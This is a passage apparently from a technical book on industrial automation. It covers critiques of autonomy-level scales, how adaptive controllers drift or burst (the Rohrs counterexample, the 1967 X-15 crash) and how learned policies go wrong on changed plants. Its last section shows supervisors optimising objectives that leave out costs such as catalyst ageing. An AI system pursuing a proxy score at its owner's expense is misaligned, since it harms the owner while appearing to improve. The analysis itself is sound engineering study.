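The comparison is harder when each system can do something that the other can't, because then someone has to supply the numbers. Antsaklis illustrates the calculation with the levels of driving automation. He gives every level the same goals, with *M*ᴳ equal to 10, and spaces the uncertainties almost evenly. Level 4 then scores 80 out of 100. When he spaces the interventions evenly instead, level 4 scores 5, while level 5 still scores 100. The levels stay in the same order, but the first choice puts a level 4 car most of the way to full autonomy and the second puts it near the bottom of the scale. If the two systems had different goals, choices like these could also change their order.

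The list of disturbances behind *M*ᵁ is more useful to a designer than the score, because engineers can test the supervisor against each disturbance, such as the warmest cooling water or a faulty sensor. The measure doesn't settle how much authority the supervisor should have, and neither does the definition it comes from.

### Why critics want to abandon levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a US military advisory panel, recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The board reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful for design. The co-chairs of its task force called the studies counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer and away from its work with an operator. They also objected that levels wrongly imply that a vehicle can operate at one level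 throughout a mission.

A single level of autonomy would not suit the column any better, because its supervisor may need different authority at ordinary loads, at full capacity and during start-up.

The Board proposed that designers explicitly divide the cognitive work between people and computers, let the division vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command, and make the trade-offs visible. This is close to setting authority function by function. The Board also concluded that the military was underusing proven autonomous functions such as automatic landing and route planning.

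Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues developed this criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), arguing that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. These roughly match capability and authority. People trust a machine too much when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and they waste its abilities when they give it less. Bradshaw and colleagues cite NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of wasted ability, because engineers managed them closely even when the rovers could have acted for themselves. Leaving the column's supervisor unattended with an untested feed would be an example of too much trust. A designer can identify either mismatch using ExxonMobil's separate scales for capability and permission, but not from a single number.

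Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that levels always have a clear order. Suppose one supervisor sets the reflux without asking, but only for a narrow range of feeds, while another handles almost any feed but needs an operator's approval. Neither is clearly more autonomous, and an engineer doesn't need to rank them to choose between them. The choice depends on how often the feed leaves the narrow range and whether an operator has time to approve changes.

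Numbered levels can also suggest that the highest level is the goal. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that much research has treated full autonomy as a "holy grail", which encourages sponsors to think that more autonomy is all they need. Gamer and Isaksson invite companies to identify their current level and the level they want to reach, and they describe level 5 as aspirational. But they add that the right level depends on risk, benefits, liability and the maturity of the technology. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not necessarily make a better agent.

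Some of the criticism concerns the misuse of scales. The Board, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, says that people often misinterpret Sheridan's levels as applying to a complete task. A designer can avoid that mistake by applying them to one function in one phase, but still faces the problem of order and must still combine the separate decisions into a plant that works.

The evidence behind the criticism is mostly expert judgement. The Board looked at studies and heard from organisations that favoured levels, but it was considering military vehicles, many of which the services had rushed into use. Neither the co-chairs' argument nor the essay by Bradshaw and colleagues is based on a comparison of designs produced with and without a scale.

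### Communication, contracts and regulation

Defenders of scales can accept most of these objections and still find levels useful. Gamer and Isaksson wanted suppliers and customers to be able to state their current level and the level they hoped to reach. They published their scale as an opinion piece to start a discussion, and expected ABB to develop more detailed levels for particular equipment. *Industrie-Sicht auf Autonomie*, a German article that applies such a scale to an industrial plant, gives much the same reason for having one.

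Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the word "agent" still has no standard definition. People use it both for a system that only calls software tools and for one that pursues an objective independently over many steps, so clearer language is needed. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time, rather than proposing a single scale.

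A plant owner can use a level as a first filter when buying a system. Asking for an ABB level 3 supervisor rules out suppliers that offer only remote monitoring, but the owner could still receive one bid for a system that waits for approval and another for a system that acts by itself. The contract would therefore have to list the decisions the system may make without approval, and the level adds little to that list.

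Regulators have more reason to use broad categories, because they need to sort many applications before studying each one. The NRC expects that higher levels may require greater scrutiny. However, the NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Public Comment Table* records that companies found problems with the boundaries between categories. Bradley Fox of the software company NuclearN.ai objected to the word "could" in the distinction between AI that could affect plant safety and AI that could not. His company already had a product running at level 1, and he said one could argue that even a search algorithm might affect safety. Ross Moore of the reactor developer Oklo thought level 4 might not clearly distinguish AI from ordinary automation.

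The NRC kept "could" to emphasise the potential effect on safety. It replied that the levels might evolve and that it would consider several criteria when deciding how closely to regulate each one. That seems the right way to use the scale, as a starting point for questions about a particular plant. The agency was still working on the questions in September 2026, when it held a public workshop on regulatory and technical considerations.

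Feng and colleagues propose a more formal use for levels. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting would require renewing the certificate. This is a sensible rule for the column, where giving the supervisor access to the vent valve would trigger a new review.

The test Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning a level is less convincing. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise the testers increase the user's involvement until it passes, and the involvement it needed determines its level. Suppose a poorly trained supervisor runs the column without asking anyone and produces impure distillate. It would fail the first round and pass only with a lot of help, so the test would rate its autonomy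 as low. In the plant, it would still act alone. The test would therefore give a reassuringly low rating to a system with too much freedom for its ability, even though they set out to keep autonomy and capability separate.

### How to find out whether a scale helps

None of the publications that present the newer scales shows that using one improves a design. Gamer and Isaksson offer a proposal, the NRC calls its levels notional, and the manufacturing model's developers rated one assembly cell themselves. Feng and colleagues sketch a test of agents, but it wouldn't test whether their levels help designers.

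A better study would give many engineering teams the same simulated column, energy objective and candidate supervisor. The researchers would randomly assign each team to use a scale of autonomy, a blank table for allocating decisions to people or the system, or its normal design method. Each team would then write the rules for what the supervisor may do and when an operator must take part.

The researchers would run every design through the same disturbances, including some the teams had not seen, with trained operators in the simulated control room. They would compare energy use, impure product, trips and the number of decisions nobody had assigned. The people scoring the designs shouldn't know which method each team had used. The comparison needs the blank table because a scale might otherwise appear to help merely by making teams spend time thinking about authority.

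The study would have to be fairly large. For a simple comparison between two groups, the number of teams needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the difference between the groups' average results, divided by the typical spread among teams. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If *d* is 0.8, each group needs 25 teams, or 75 in all. If it is 0.5, each needs 64, or 192 in all. Students would be easier to recruit, but their results might not hold for engineers who design plants for a living.

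The claim about communication would be easier to test. Researchers could give some pairs of buyers and suppliers the system's level on the scale, and give other pairs a two-sentence description instead. They would then ask each buyer and supplier separately which of twenty decisions the system may take without approval. If the pairs given the level agreed no more often than the others, even the argument from shared vocabulary would be weak. If they agreed more often but the scale did not improve the teams' designs, a plant could assign its decisions first and add the level afterwards for the contract.

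## How adaptive controllers go wrong when conditions change

A plant's owner decides how far to trust a supervisor partly by its past behavior, but past behavior can be a poor guide to an adaptive system because its settings keep changing. Control engineers met this problem decades before anyone put a neural network in charge of a plant, and even a single temperature loop can show it.

### A temperature loop that tunes itself

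Suppose engineers want the column's temperature loop to choose its own gain. Let *y* be the tray temperature's distance from its usual value in degrees, *u* the change in the steam valve's opening in per cent, and *t* the time in minutes. The tray responds as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2u$$

but the engineers don't know the coefficients 1 and 2. They do know how they would like the tray to follow a setpoint *r*, and they write this down as a reference model:

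$$\frac{dy_m}{dt} = -3y_m + 3r$$

The controller has two adjustable gains, *g* for the setpoint and *k* for the feedback:

$$u = g\,r - k\,y$$

With *k* = 1 and *g* = 1.5, the tray would behave exactly like the model. To find these values, the controller compares the tray with the model and changes each gain in proportion to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies:

$$e = y - y_m,\qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma\,e\,y,\qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\gamma\,e\,r$$

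where *γ* sets the speed of adaptation. If the tray is warm and warmer than the model, for example, *k* rises and the controller cuts the steam harder.

A short proof shows that the rule works. Define

$$W = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac1\gamma\left[(k-1)^2 + (g-1.5)^2\right]$$

which is zero only when the error is zero and both gains are right. Differentiating *W* and substituting the equations above cancels every term except one:

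$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -3e^2$$

*W* can therefore never grow, and the error shrinks to zero. The proof depends on the tray following that simple equation and on nothing else disturbing it. It also shows only that the error vanishes, so the gains may settle at values other than 1 and 1.5.

### Drift behind a good temperature reading

Now let a slightly warmer feed add a steady half degree to the tray, while the setpoint stays where it was. With *r* and *y*ₘ both zero, the error is *y* itself, so the rule becomes

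$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma\,y^2$$

A square can't be negative, so the gain can only rise. Feedback shrinks a steady disturbance *d* to *d*/(1 + 2*k*), and putting this into the rule gives

$$(1+2k)^3 = 27 + 6\,\gamma\,d^2\,t$$

for a loop that starts at *k* = 1. The valve and thermometer also lag by about eight seconds in total, which the engineers left out of their equation because it seemed too small to matter. With that lag, a standard stability test shows that the loop oscillates once *k* passes 17. The table takes *γ* = 1.

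| Time since the feed warmed | Gain *k* | Temperature error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.167° |
| 1 day | 6.0 | 0.039° |
| 7 days | 11.9 | 0.020° |
| 20 days | 17.0 | 0.014°, then growing oscillation |

An operator would see temperature control improve every day for nearly three weeks. Then the tray temperature would start swinging about every 23 seconds, with no new disturbance to explain it. An integral term, as in an ordinary loop, would remove a constant half-degree offset but not a disturbance that comes and goes, whose square is also positive.

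### Why quiet data cause bursts

Other adaptive controllers estimate the plant's response from recent data and calculate the gain from the estimate. They fail in a different way. The better they control the plant, the more likely they are to fail, because the valve moves less and the data then give a less accurate estimate. Suppose a tray's temperature truly changes by 2 degrees for each 1 per cent the valve moves, the thermometer's random error is 0.1 degrees, and the controller uses the last 100 readings. If the valve has typically moved by 1 per cent, the estimate of 2 has a standard error of 0.01. If the tray has been so calm that the valve has typically moved by only 0.01 per cent, the standard error is 1.

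The estimate then has about a 1 in 28 chance of being 0.2 or lower. A controller that sets its gain in inverse proportion to the estimate would raise the gain from its normal 2 to 20, past the stability limit. The tray starts to oscillate, and the valve moves enough to make the data informative again. The estimate returns to 2, the oscillation dies down, and the quiet period that caused it begins again. Engineers call these episodes bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces them to disturbances combined with a lack of persistent excitation, which means that the inputs don't vary enough to tell the plant's parameters apart.

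### The counterexample that shook the field

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proofs of stability for several adaptive algorithms, all depending on assumptions like the two above. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little it took to break them. Their plant was

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\;u$$

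where *s* stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is the tray equation above, with seconds in place of minutes, and is all that the adaptive controller was designed for. The second is a fast, well-damped lag of the kind that any real valve or sensor has. The simulations began with gains of 0.65 and 1.14, at which the loop was stable.

| Setpoint | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
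|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | Stable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output settles for a long time, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the swing it was meant to cancel. A designer can keep that frequency out of the setpoint. The last two rows are more troubling because they show drift from disturbances with no special frequency, and nobody can choose the disturbances that reach a plant. With a constant setpoint, none of the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues analysed could counter the drift at any frequency they tried. Smaller disturbances only delayed the failure. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at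 the output, so in the column example, halving the warming of the feed to a quarter of a degree would extend it from twenty days to about eighty.

They concluded that engineers should use such algorithms only where a known stable backup controller, or some similar safety net, could take over.

In a commentary printed after the paper, the control theorist Karl Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant setpoint provides only enough information to determine one gain, and the controller was adjusting two. On the column, any pair of gains with 2*g* = 1 + 2*k* holds the tray at its setpoint, so disturbances can push the gains along that line without producing an error that would bring them back. Åström proposed monitoring the data and, when they are uninformative, either adding a test signal or stopping adaptation.

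The two explanations are compatible, but Åström's is more useful to a plant engineer, who can use it to decide when to stop adapting. A test signal can help, but Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that it must be strong enough, and slow enough, to outweigh the disturbances. On the column, that would mean deliberately varying the temperature of a product that customers want kept constant.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

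The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened to the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. Only the third of the three aircraft had the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the system reduced the gain when it detected oscillation at the frequencies where instability would first appear. Otherwise it increased the gain, so that control stayed as tight as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with conventional controls, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

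On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the electrical system. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre became excessive, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. It went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but with a good chance of landing. Seven seconds later, according to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they would go. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

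The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft leave its heading because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo, and that the adaptive system then caused the break-up. Barshi and colleagues re-examined the accident for NASA decades later and shifted much of the responsibility from the pilot to management, design and ground control. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

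| Factor | Part played by the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Managers did not require environmental testing of the probe that arced | None |
| Ground control did not abort the flight, despite signs of malfunction | None |
| One cockpit instrument had two display modes, which Adams probably confused | None |
| Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance | Its design let a fault in the system interfere with the pilot's control |
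| Adams apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control | It stayed active and could still oscillate |
| Oscillating control surfaces overloaded the airframe | Direct cause |

The adaptive controller therefore didn't start the accident, but it destroyed an aircraft that might have been saved. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Its rule made such high gain likely in thin air, where control surfaces have little effect, so the system detects no oscillation and keeps raising the gain. The dive took the aircraft into dense air within seconds. According to NASA, the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing pitch as the pressure of the air increased.

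Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modelling the electrical fault as one control surface losing 80 per cent of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had, but with a modern adaptive controller it completed the flight. They concluded that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the size and form of the fault, the simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and a better controller would not have corrected a confusing display or a silent control room.

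In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. But few crewed vehicles have had such systems, so the absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Repairs and what they cost

Theorists answered the counterexample with several changes to the adjustment rule. Here are three of them on the column, with the same half-degree disturbance.

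| Repair | Rule on the column | Where the gain settles | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Don't adjust while the error is under 0.1° | 2.0 | 0.10° |
| Bounded parameters | Never let *k* exceed 10 | 10.0 | 0.024° |
| Leakage | Subtract 0.001*k* from the rate of change | 3.6 | 0.060° |

All three stop the drift, but each depends on something the engineers may not know. The dead zone has to suit the size of the disturbance. If the feed warms the tray by more than about 3.5 degrees, the gain passes 17 before the error shrinks to a tenth of a degree.

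A bound on the gain has to suit the plant. If a new feedstock makes the tray respond twice as strongly to steam, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8.5, so the bound of 10 no longer protects it. When the bound is right, this repair has the strongest theoretical support. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth version of the bound, known as projection, keeps a controller robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof covers only linear plants whose internal states can all be measured, which excludes most distillation columns.

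Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero. It works without knowledge of the disturbance, but in a quiet period the column's gain would halve about every twelve hours, and the controller would lose what it had learned. Leakage also weakens the guarantee. In the worked example in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), the bound on the remaining error is proportional to the unknown parameter that the controller was supposed to find, so nobody can calculate the bound beforehand. By the same formula, reducing an already small leak doesn't tighten the bound.

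A fourth repair is to stop adapting once control is good enough. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) tested this on a half-metre aluminium beam clamped at one end. One shaker vibrated the beam 20 times a second, and an adaptive controller with 30 adjustable coefficients drove a second shaker to cancel the movement at the tip. In one run, the controller kept adapting after it had succeeded, and its coefficients drifted and the vibration got worse again. In the other, the controller froze the coefficients whenever a running average of the vibration's size fell below a threshold, which kept the coefficients bounded and the vibration low.

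An ordinary dead zone would suit the beam less well, because a vibrating tip passes through zero 40 times a second however badly it is shaking. Averaging solves this problem, and as the rule is written, adaptation resumes if the average rises above the threshold again. The controller must still be able to bring the average below the threshold, or it will never stop adapting. The test was also easy, because the beam had a single steady disturbance whose frequency the designers had built into the controller. Paredes Salazar and Goel leave a mathematical guarantee for future work.

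All of these repairs give up some of the ability to adapt. *Adaptive Control* (2024) therefore recommends first designing a robust fixed controller, which handles the expected range of plants without changing its settings, and considering adaptation if that controller can't perform well enough over the whole range. A fixed controller also performs as designed from the moment the plant changes, while an adaptive one needs time to adjust.

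### A trained policy on a changed plant

Reinforcement learning replaces the two gains with thousands of network weights, but it can fail in similar ways. Suppose engineers train a policy on a simulator of the tray and then freeze it. Training rewards keeping errors small, so the policy might end up equivalent to *k* = 12, which is stable in the simulator and holds the half-degree disturbance to 0.02 degrees. If scale then builds up in the reboiler and halves the tray's response to steam, the error roughly doubles, which slightly lowers purity or raises energy use. The feedstock that doubles the response is far worse, because it lowers the stability limit to 8.5 and the frozen policy makes the column oscillate.

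Engineers can guard against this by varying the simulated plant during training. A policy trained on everything from half to double the usual response would have to keep its gain below 8.5. At a gain of 8, the error on the normal plant would be 0.029 degrees instead of 0.020, a modest increase, and the controller would still work with the new feed. This is the robust fixed design that *Adaptive Control* recommends, reached by training instead of algebra, and it works only for changes that the engineers thought to simulate.

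A new feedstock is also hard to detect from the readings alone. The tray temperature may stay within its usual range even though the same temperature now corresponds to a different composition, so an alarm for unusual inputs would not go off. Comparing the tray's response to each valve movement with the simulator's prediction is more informative, because the new feedstock has changed how the tray responds.

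When a sensor fails, the comparison reverses and the frozen controller does better than the adaptive one. Suppose the thermometer sticks at half a degree above the setpoint. A frozen controller with *k* = 1 closes the valve by half a per cent and leaves it there, which cools the tray by one degree. The self-tuning controller's measured error never shrinks, so its gain rises by 0.25 every minute. After 64 minutes the gain has reached 17 and the tray is about 17 degrees too cold. If a technician then repairs the thermometer, the loop resumes with a gain at the edge of instability.

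Policies trained on past data start with data that varies too little, as the networks in the chiller trials did. One would expect this from Åström's argument, since records from a well-run plant show little about how it would behave if run differently. The chiller controller's occasional experimental moves served the same purpose as Åström's test signal.

Learning in operation can also cause drift, though of a less systematic kind. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the weights *θ* by

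$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u\mid y)$$

where *α* is the step size, *A* is how much better the result was than expected, and the last factor is the direction in weight space that would make the chosen move *u* more likely. Here too a measure of success multiplies a signal. Luck with the weather or the feed enters *A* and pushes the weights at random. Where the weights matter to the result, later rewards push them back, but where they make no difference under present conditions, nothing does. Random steps of 0.01 every five minutes would typically carry such a weight 0.93 from its starting point in a month. Nobody would notice until conditions changed and the weight began to matter.

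### Freezing, retraining or learning in operation

A designer has three ways to handle a policy that will outlast the conditions it was trained for.

| Event | Frozen policy | Retrained offline | Learns in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wear | Losses keep growing | Losses grow until the next version | Adjusts as it goes |
| New feedstock | Wrong until people replace it | Wrong until there are data on the new feed | Adjusts, perhaps after some bad moves |
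| Stuck sensor | Makes a limited error | Bad readings may get into the training data | Keeps adjusting to a false error |
| What acceptance tests cover | The policy in use | Each version that people test | Only the policy it started with |

For slow wear, a little arithmetic helps. Suppose wear adds 20 dollars to the plant's daily losses for each day since the last training, and that retraining and testing a new version costs 25,000 dollars. If *R* is that cost and *w* the daily increase, the cheapest interval between versions is

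$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{w}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 25{,}000}{20}} = 50\text{ days}$$

and wear and retraining together then cost 1,000 dollars a day. That is the most a policy could save by learning in operation. If one bad adaptation would cost 5 million dollars, learning in operation pays only if the chance of it is below 1 in 5,000 a day. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the owner would need about 15,000 days without a failure, or 41 years. If the worst outcome is an uncomfortable afternoon in an office building that costs 2,000 dollars, learning pays even if it goes wrong every third day.

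None of the deployments in Yokkaichi, Google's data centres or the two buildings compared a frozen policy with one that kept learning, so the choice has to rest on reasoning like this. It favours a frozen policy with offline retraining for any process that can do serious damage, which is how the staff at Yokkaichi already work. However, data collected under a good policy vary little, which leaves the retrained version little to learn from. Engineers may have to schedule small, supervised changes to the settings before each retraining.

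A feedstock that changes overnight needs a different solution, because wear calculations and a 50-day cycle don't help on the first morning. If the plant buys from a few known suppliers, engineers can train and test a policy for each feed, and operators can select the matching one when a delivery arrives. This is similar to gain scheduling in an ordinary control loop.

### What would count as evidence

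Engineers who claim that an adaptive controller will stay within its intended behaviour have to specify which changes the claim covers. For the tray, they might specify a response between half and double the normal value, disturbances of up to five degrees, and a total lag of no more than eight seconds in the valve and thermometer. Antsaklis points out that the uncertainties may be too large for any control policy to achieve the goals, so engineers should first settle whether any controller could do the job.

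Engineers can then calculate whether the loop is stable at every gain the controller could reach, on every plant in that range. With these figures, the gain has to stay below 8.5, and a cautious designer might cap it at 4. Engineers can't do the same calculation for each weight in a network, but they can cap how sharply the network's output changes with each reading.

An adaptive controller can be stable at each fixed setting and still become unstable as its settings change. In one simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the system became violently unstable while its gains were still well within the range where a fixed controller would have been stable. The designer therefore also has to limit how fast the controller adapts and test it while it is adapting.

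Ordinary acceptance tests would miss the drift. After a week-long trial of the self-tuning loop, the temperature error would have fallen to an eighth of its starting value, but the gain would be two-thirds of the way to failure. Engineers can use the square law to shorten the test, since a disturbance of five degrees, ten times the original, would cause the instability in about five hours instead of twenty days. They should record the gains as well as the temperature, and test the loop with a stuck thermometer, a sudden change of feed, and a long calm followed by a large change of setpoint.

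A good service record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The X-15 with the MH-96 returned from 64 flights before the one that killed Adams. At 95 per cent confidence, 64 successes rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 21. In service, the most useful evidence is a log of the controller's parameters, with an alarm for when they keep changing after the plant's performance has stopped improving. On the tray, such an alarm could have sounded in the first week, when the gain had doubled since the first day to reduce the temperature error by another fiftieth of a degree.

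## How a broad objective can miss what was intended

If a control loop's gain drifts until the tray temperature swings, or a supervisory controller misses its quality target, operators can see the failure in the plant's readings. If people left something out of the objective, the failure is harder to notice, because a system that pursues the objective well may be improving every reading the manager watches.

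### A catalyst with no price

Consider an invented reactor rated at 100 tonnes of product a day, with pumps and vessels that can carry 160. Each tonne earns 200 dollars before energy, and the energy bill grows with the square of the load. The manager asks the supervisor to maximise earnings minus energy cost:

$$J = 200q - 0.8q^2$$

where *q* is the load in tonnes a day. By this formula the best load is 125 tonnes, which scores 12,500 dollars a day against 12,000 at the rated load. The supervisor finds it and runs the reactor a quarter above its rating.

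The formula leaves out the catalyst, the material that makes the reaction fast enough to be worth running. A fresh charge costs 600,000 dollars and lasts 600 days at the rated load, or 1,000 dollars a day. Higher loads need a hotter reactor, which ages the catalyst faster. If the ageing rate rises with the fourth power of the load, the real profit is

$$P = J - 1000\left(\frac{q}{100}\right)^4$$

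At 125 tonnes the catalyst lasts 246 days, and the plant makes 10,059 dollars a day instead of the 11,000 it would make at the rated load. The owner loses 941 dollars a day, although the supervisor's score has risen by 500 dollars a day. It may be eight months before anyone notices. Everyone at the plant knows what a new charge of catalyst costs, so an experienced operator would have stayed near 100 tonnes without being told, and the manager never thought to write the cost down.

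Researchers run into this even in problems they design themselves. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine for testing learning controllers. The benchmark's standard reward subtracts the machine's consumption and fatigue, which encourages a controller to do as little as possible. Rewarding only closeness to the setpoint doesn't penalize control effort, so the controller tends to swing between extremes instead.

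### A penalty, a limit or an order of priorities

The table compares several repairs on the reactor, at the ordinary margin and in a better market where each tonne earns 240 dollars.

| Instruction to the supervisor | Load at $200 a tonne | Real profit per day | Load at $240 a tonne | Real profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings minus energy | 125 | $10,059 | 150 | $12,938 |
| The same, minus the full cost of ageing | 100 | $11,000 | 113.5 | $15,275 |
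| The same, minus half the cost of ageing | 108.9 | $10,887 | 125.4 | $15,044 |
| Earnings minus energy, never above 100 tonnes | 100 | $11,000 | 100 | $15,000 |
| Meet orders of 105 tonnes, then least ageing, then profit | 105 | $10,964 | 105 | $15,164 |

With the right penalty for catalyst ageing, the supervisor returns to 100 tonnes and goes higher only when market conditions justify wearing out the catalyst sooner. A penalty half the correct size still recovers 88 per cent of the loss at the ordinary margin. Including a rough estimate of a missing cost is therefore much better than leaving it out, at least where the cost rises smoothly.

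To set the penalty, though, engineers need some idea of the ageing curve, and they may have to run the plant at several loads for months to measure it. A penalty also lets the system accept more wear whenever the gain outweighs the penalty, which is reasonable for a catalyst but not for a vessel that could burst. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) trains a controller to change product grades in a simulated polymer reactor, with a penalty of 1,000 points if the temperature falls below −50°C. A controller that maximises its average score would accept a 1 per cent chance of that penalty for any gain above ten points. The paper calls the fall a thermal runaway, which normally means an uncontrolled rise, so unless that is a misprint, the penalty applies to low temperatures when it should apply to high ones.

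The owner can set a hard limit of 100 tonnes without an ageing curve. The limit costs nothing at the ordinary margin, but in the better market it costs the owner 275 dollars a day. It also restricts only the load, so ageing can still increase for other reasons. Suppose the supervisor can also set the reactor temperature, and that raising it by ten degrees yields 300 dollars a day of extra product but doubles the ageing rate. The supervisor will raise the temperature while keeping the load at exactly 100 tonnes, and the owner will lose 700 dollars a day.

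Under a strict order of priorities, the system meets the first goal as far as possible and considers the second only among the options that remain. Putting least ageing first would shut the reactor down, since an idle catalyst lasts longest. In the table, customers' orders come first, and the supervisor runs at 105 tonnes in both markets. Profit never affects the decision, because the first two goals leave only one possible load. If the sales staff book 140 tonnes a day, the supervisor runs at 140, the catalyst lasts 156 days and profit at the ordinary margin falls to about 8,480 dollars. The manager might have preferred to turn some of those orders away, but strict priorities don't allow that trade-off. They are most useful when the supervisor can't satisfy every limit, because they determine which one to relax. The column's energy objective left that choice open.

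Engineers can also set a target for wear. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (2020), a learning program controls a simulated motor with the goal of having it wear out at a chosen time. The reward weights the gap between desired and actual remaining life ten times as heavily as its other terms. A supervisor trained this way would be rewarded for using up the reactor's catalyst just as the next planned shutdown began. This would suit a plant that always replaces the catalyst at shutdowns, where unused life is worth nothing, but it depends on a good estimate of remaining life.

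Whichever fix people choose, they will want to revise it. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (2023) makes that easier by training one policy to work under many weightings of its objectives, such as consumption and fatigue on the Industrial Benchmark. A manager who found that the controller gave fatigue too little weight could then increase that weight without retraining it. But the manager can adjust only the factors that somebody thought to include before training.

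### Lost reasons, hidden conflicts and outdated goals

Objectives also go wrong after people have written them correctly. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes three ways this happens in plants where schedulers, energy managers and vehicle fleets each have their own goals.

"Lost intent" occurs when people turn a goal into setpoints without recording the reason. For example, when the engineer who limited the reactor to 100 tonnes retires, the limit remains in the control system with no explanation of why it was set.

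"Stale intent" is an objective that remains in force after its context has changed, such as a production target for an order that the customer has cancelled. Suppose the reactor's catalyst is replaced with one that ages half as fast. The best load would then be about 109 tonnes, and the old limit would waste about 90 dollars a day. A new engineer who doesn't know whether the limit protects the catalyst or a relief valve would be sensible to leave it alone, so an outdated limit can stay in force for years after the reason for it is forgotten.

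"Silent conflict" arises when two agents have incompatible objectives and neither has information about the other's. The conflict becomes apparent only when one of them misses a target or the plant reaches a physical limit. Until now, integration engineers have settled such conflicts at design time, and operators have caught the rest by watching the process. Markaj and colleagues worry that this safeguard will disappear without a replacement as plants rely less on people.

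They propose a layer of software between whoever sets the goals and the controllers that carry them out. It stores each intention as four linked parts:

$$\text{Intention} = \langle G, A, R, C\rangle$$

*G* is the goal, *A* the general strategy, *R* the requirements and *C* the context in which the intention is valid. The reactor's limit might have the goal of making the catalyst last until the spring shutdown, the strategy of restricting the load, a requirement of at most 100 tonnes a day, and the present type of catalyst as its context. When the catalyst changes, the recorded context no longer applies, so somebody should review the limit. The layer also stores the source of each intention.

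An operator or agent states a goal in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into the four parts. The model may use only terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the plant's concepts and how they relate. Conventional code then compares the new intention with all active ones and reports a conflict if two make incompatible demands on the same resource at the same time. The layer explains the conflict and may suggest a solution, but it does not control equipment. A person or the agent concerned decides whether to accept the suggestion.

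Markaj and colleagues tested the layer on one conflict. A production scheduler registered a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that would draw about 92 per cent of the plant's peak electrical load. An energy manager registered a cap of 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The layer reported that the batch would exceed the cap by 12 percentage points, and suggested reducing the batch's demand or delaying it until 17:00. In a simple simulation of the plant's load, the batch exceeded the cap when it ran as scheduled without the layer, but not when it was delayed.

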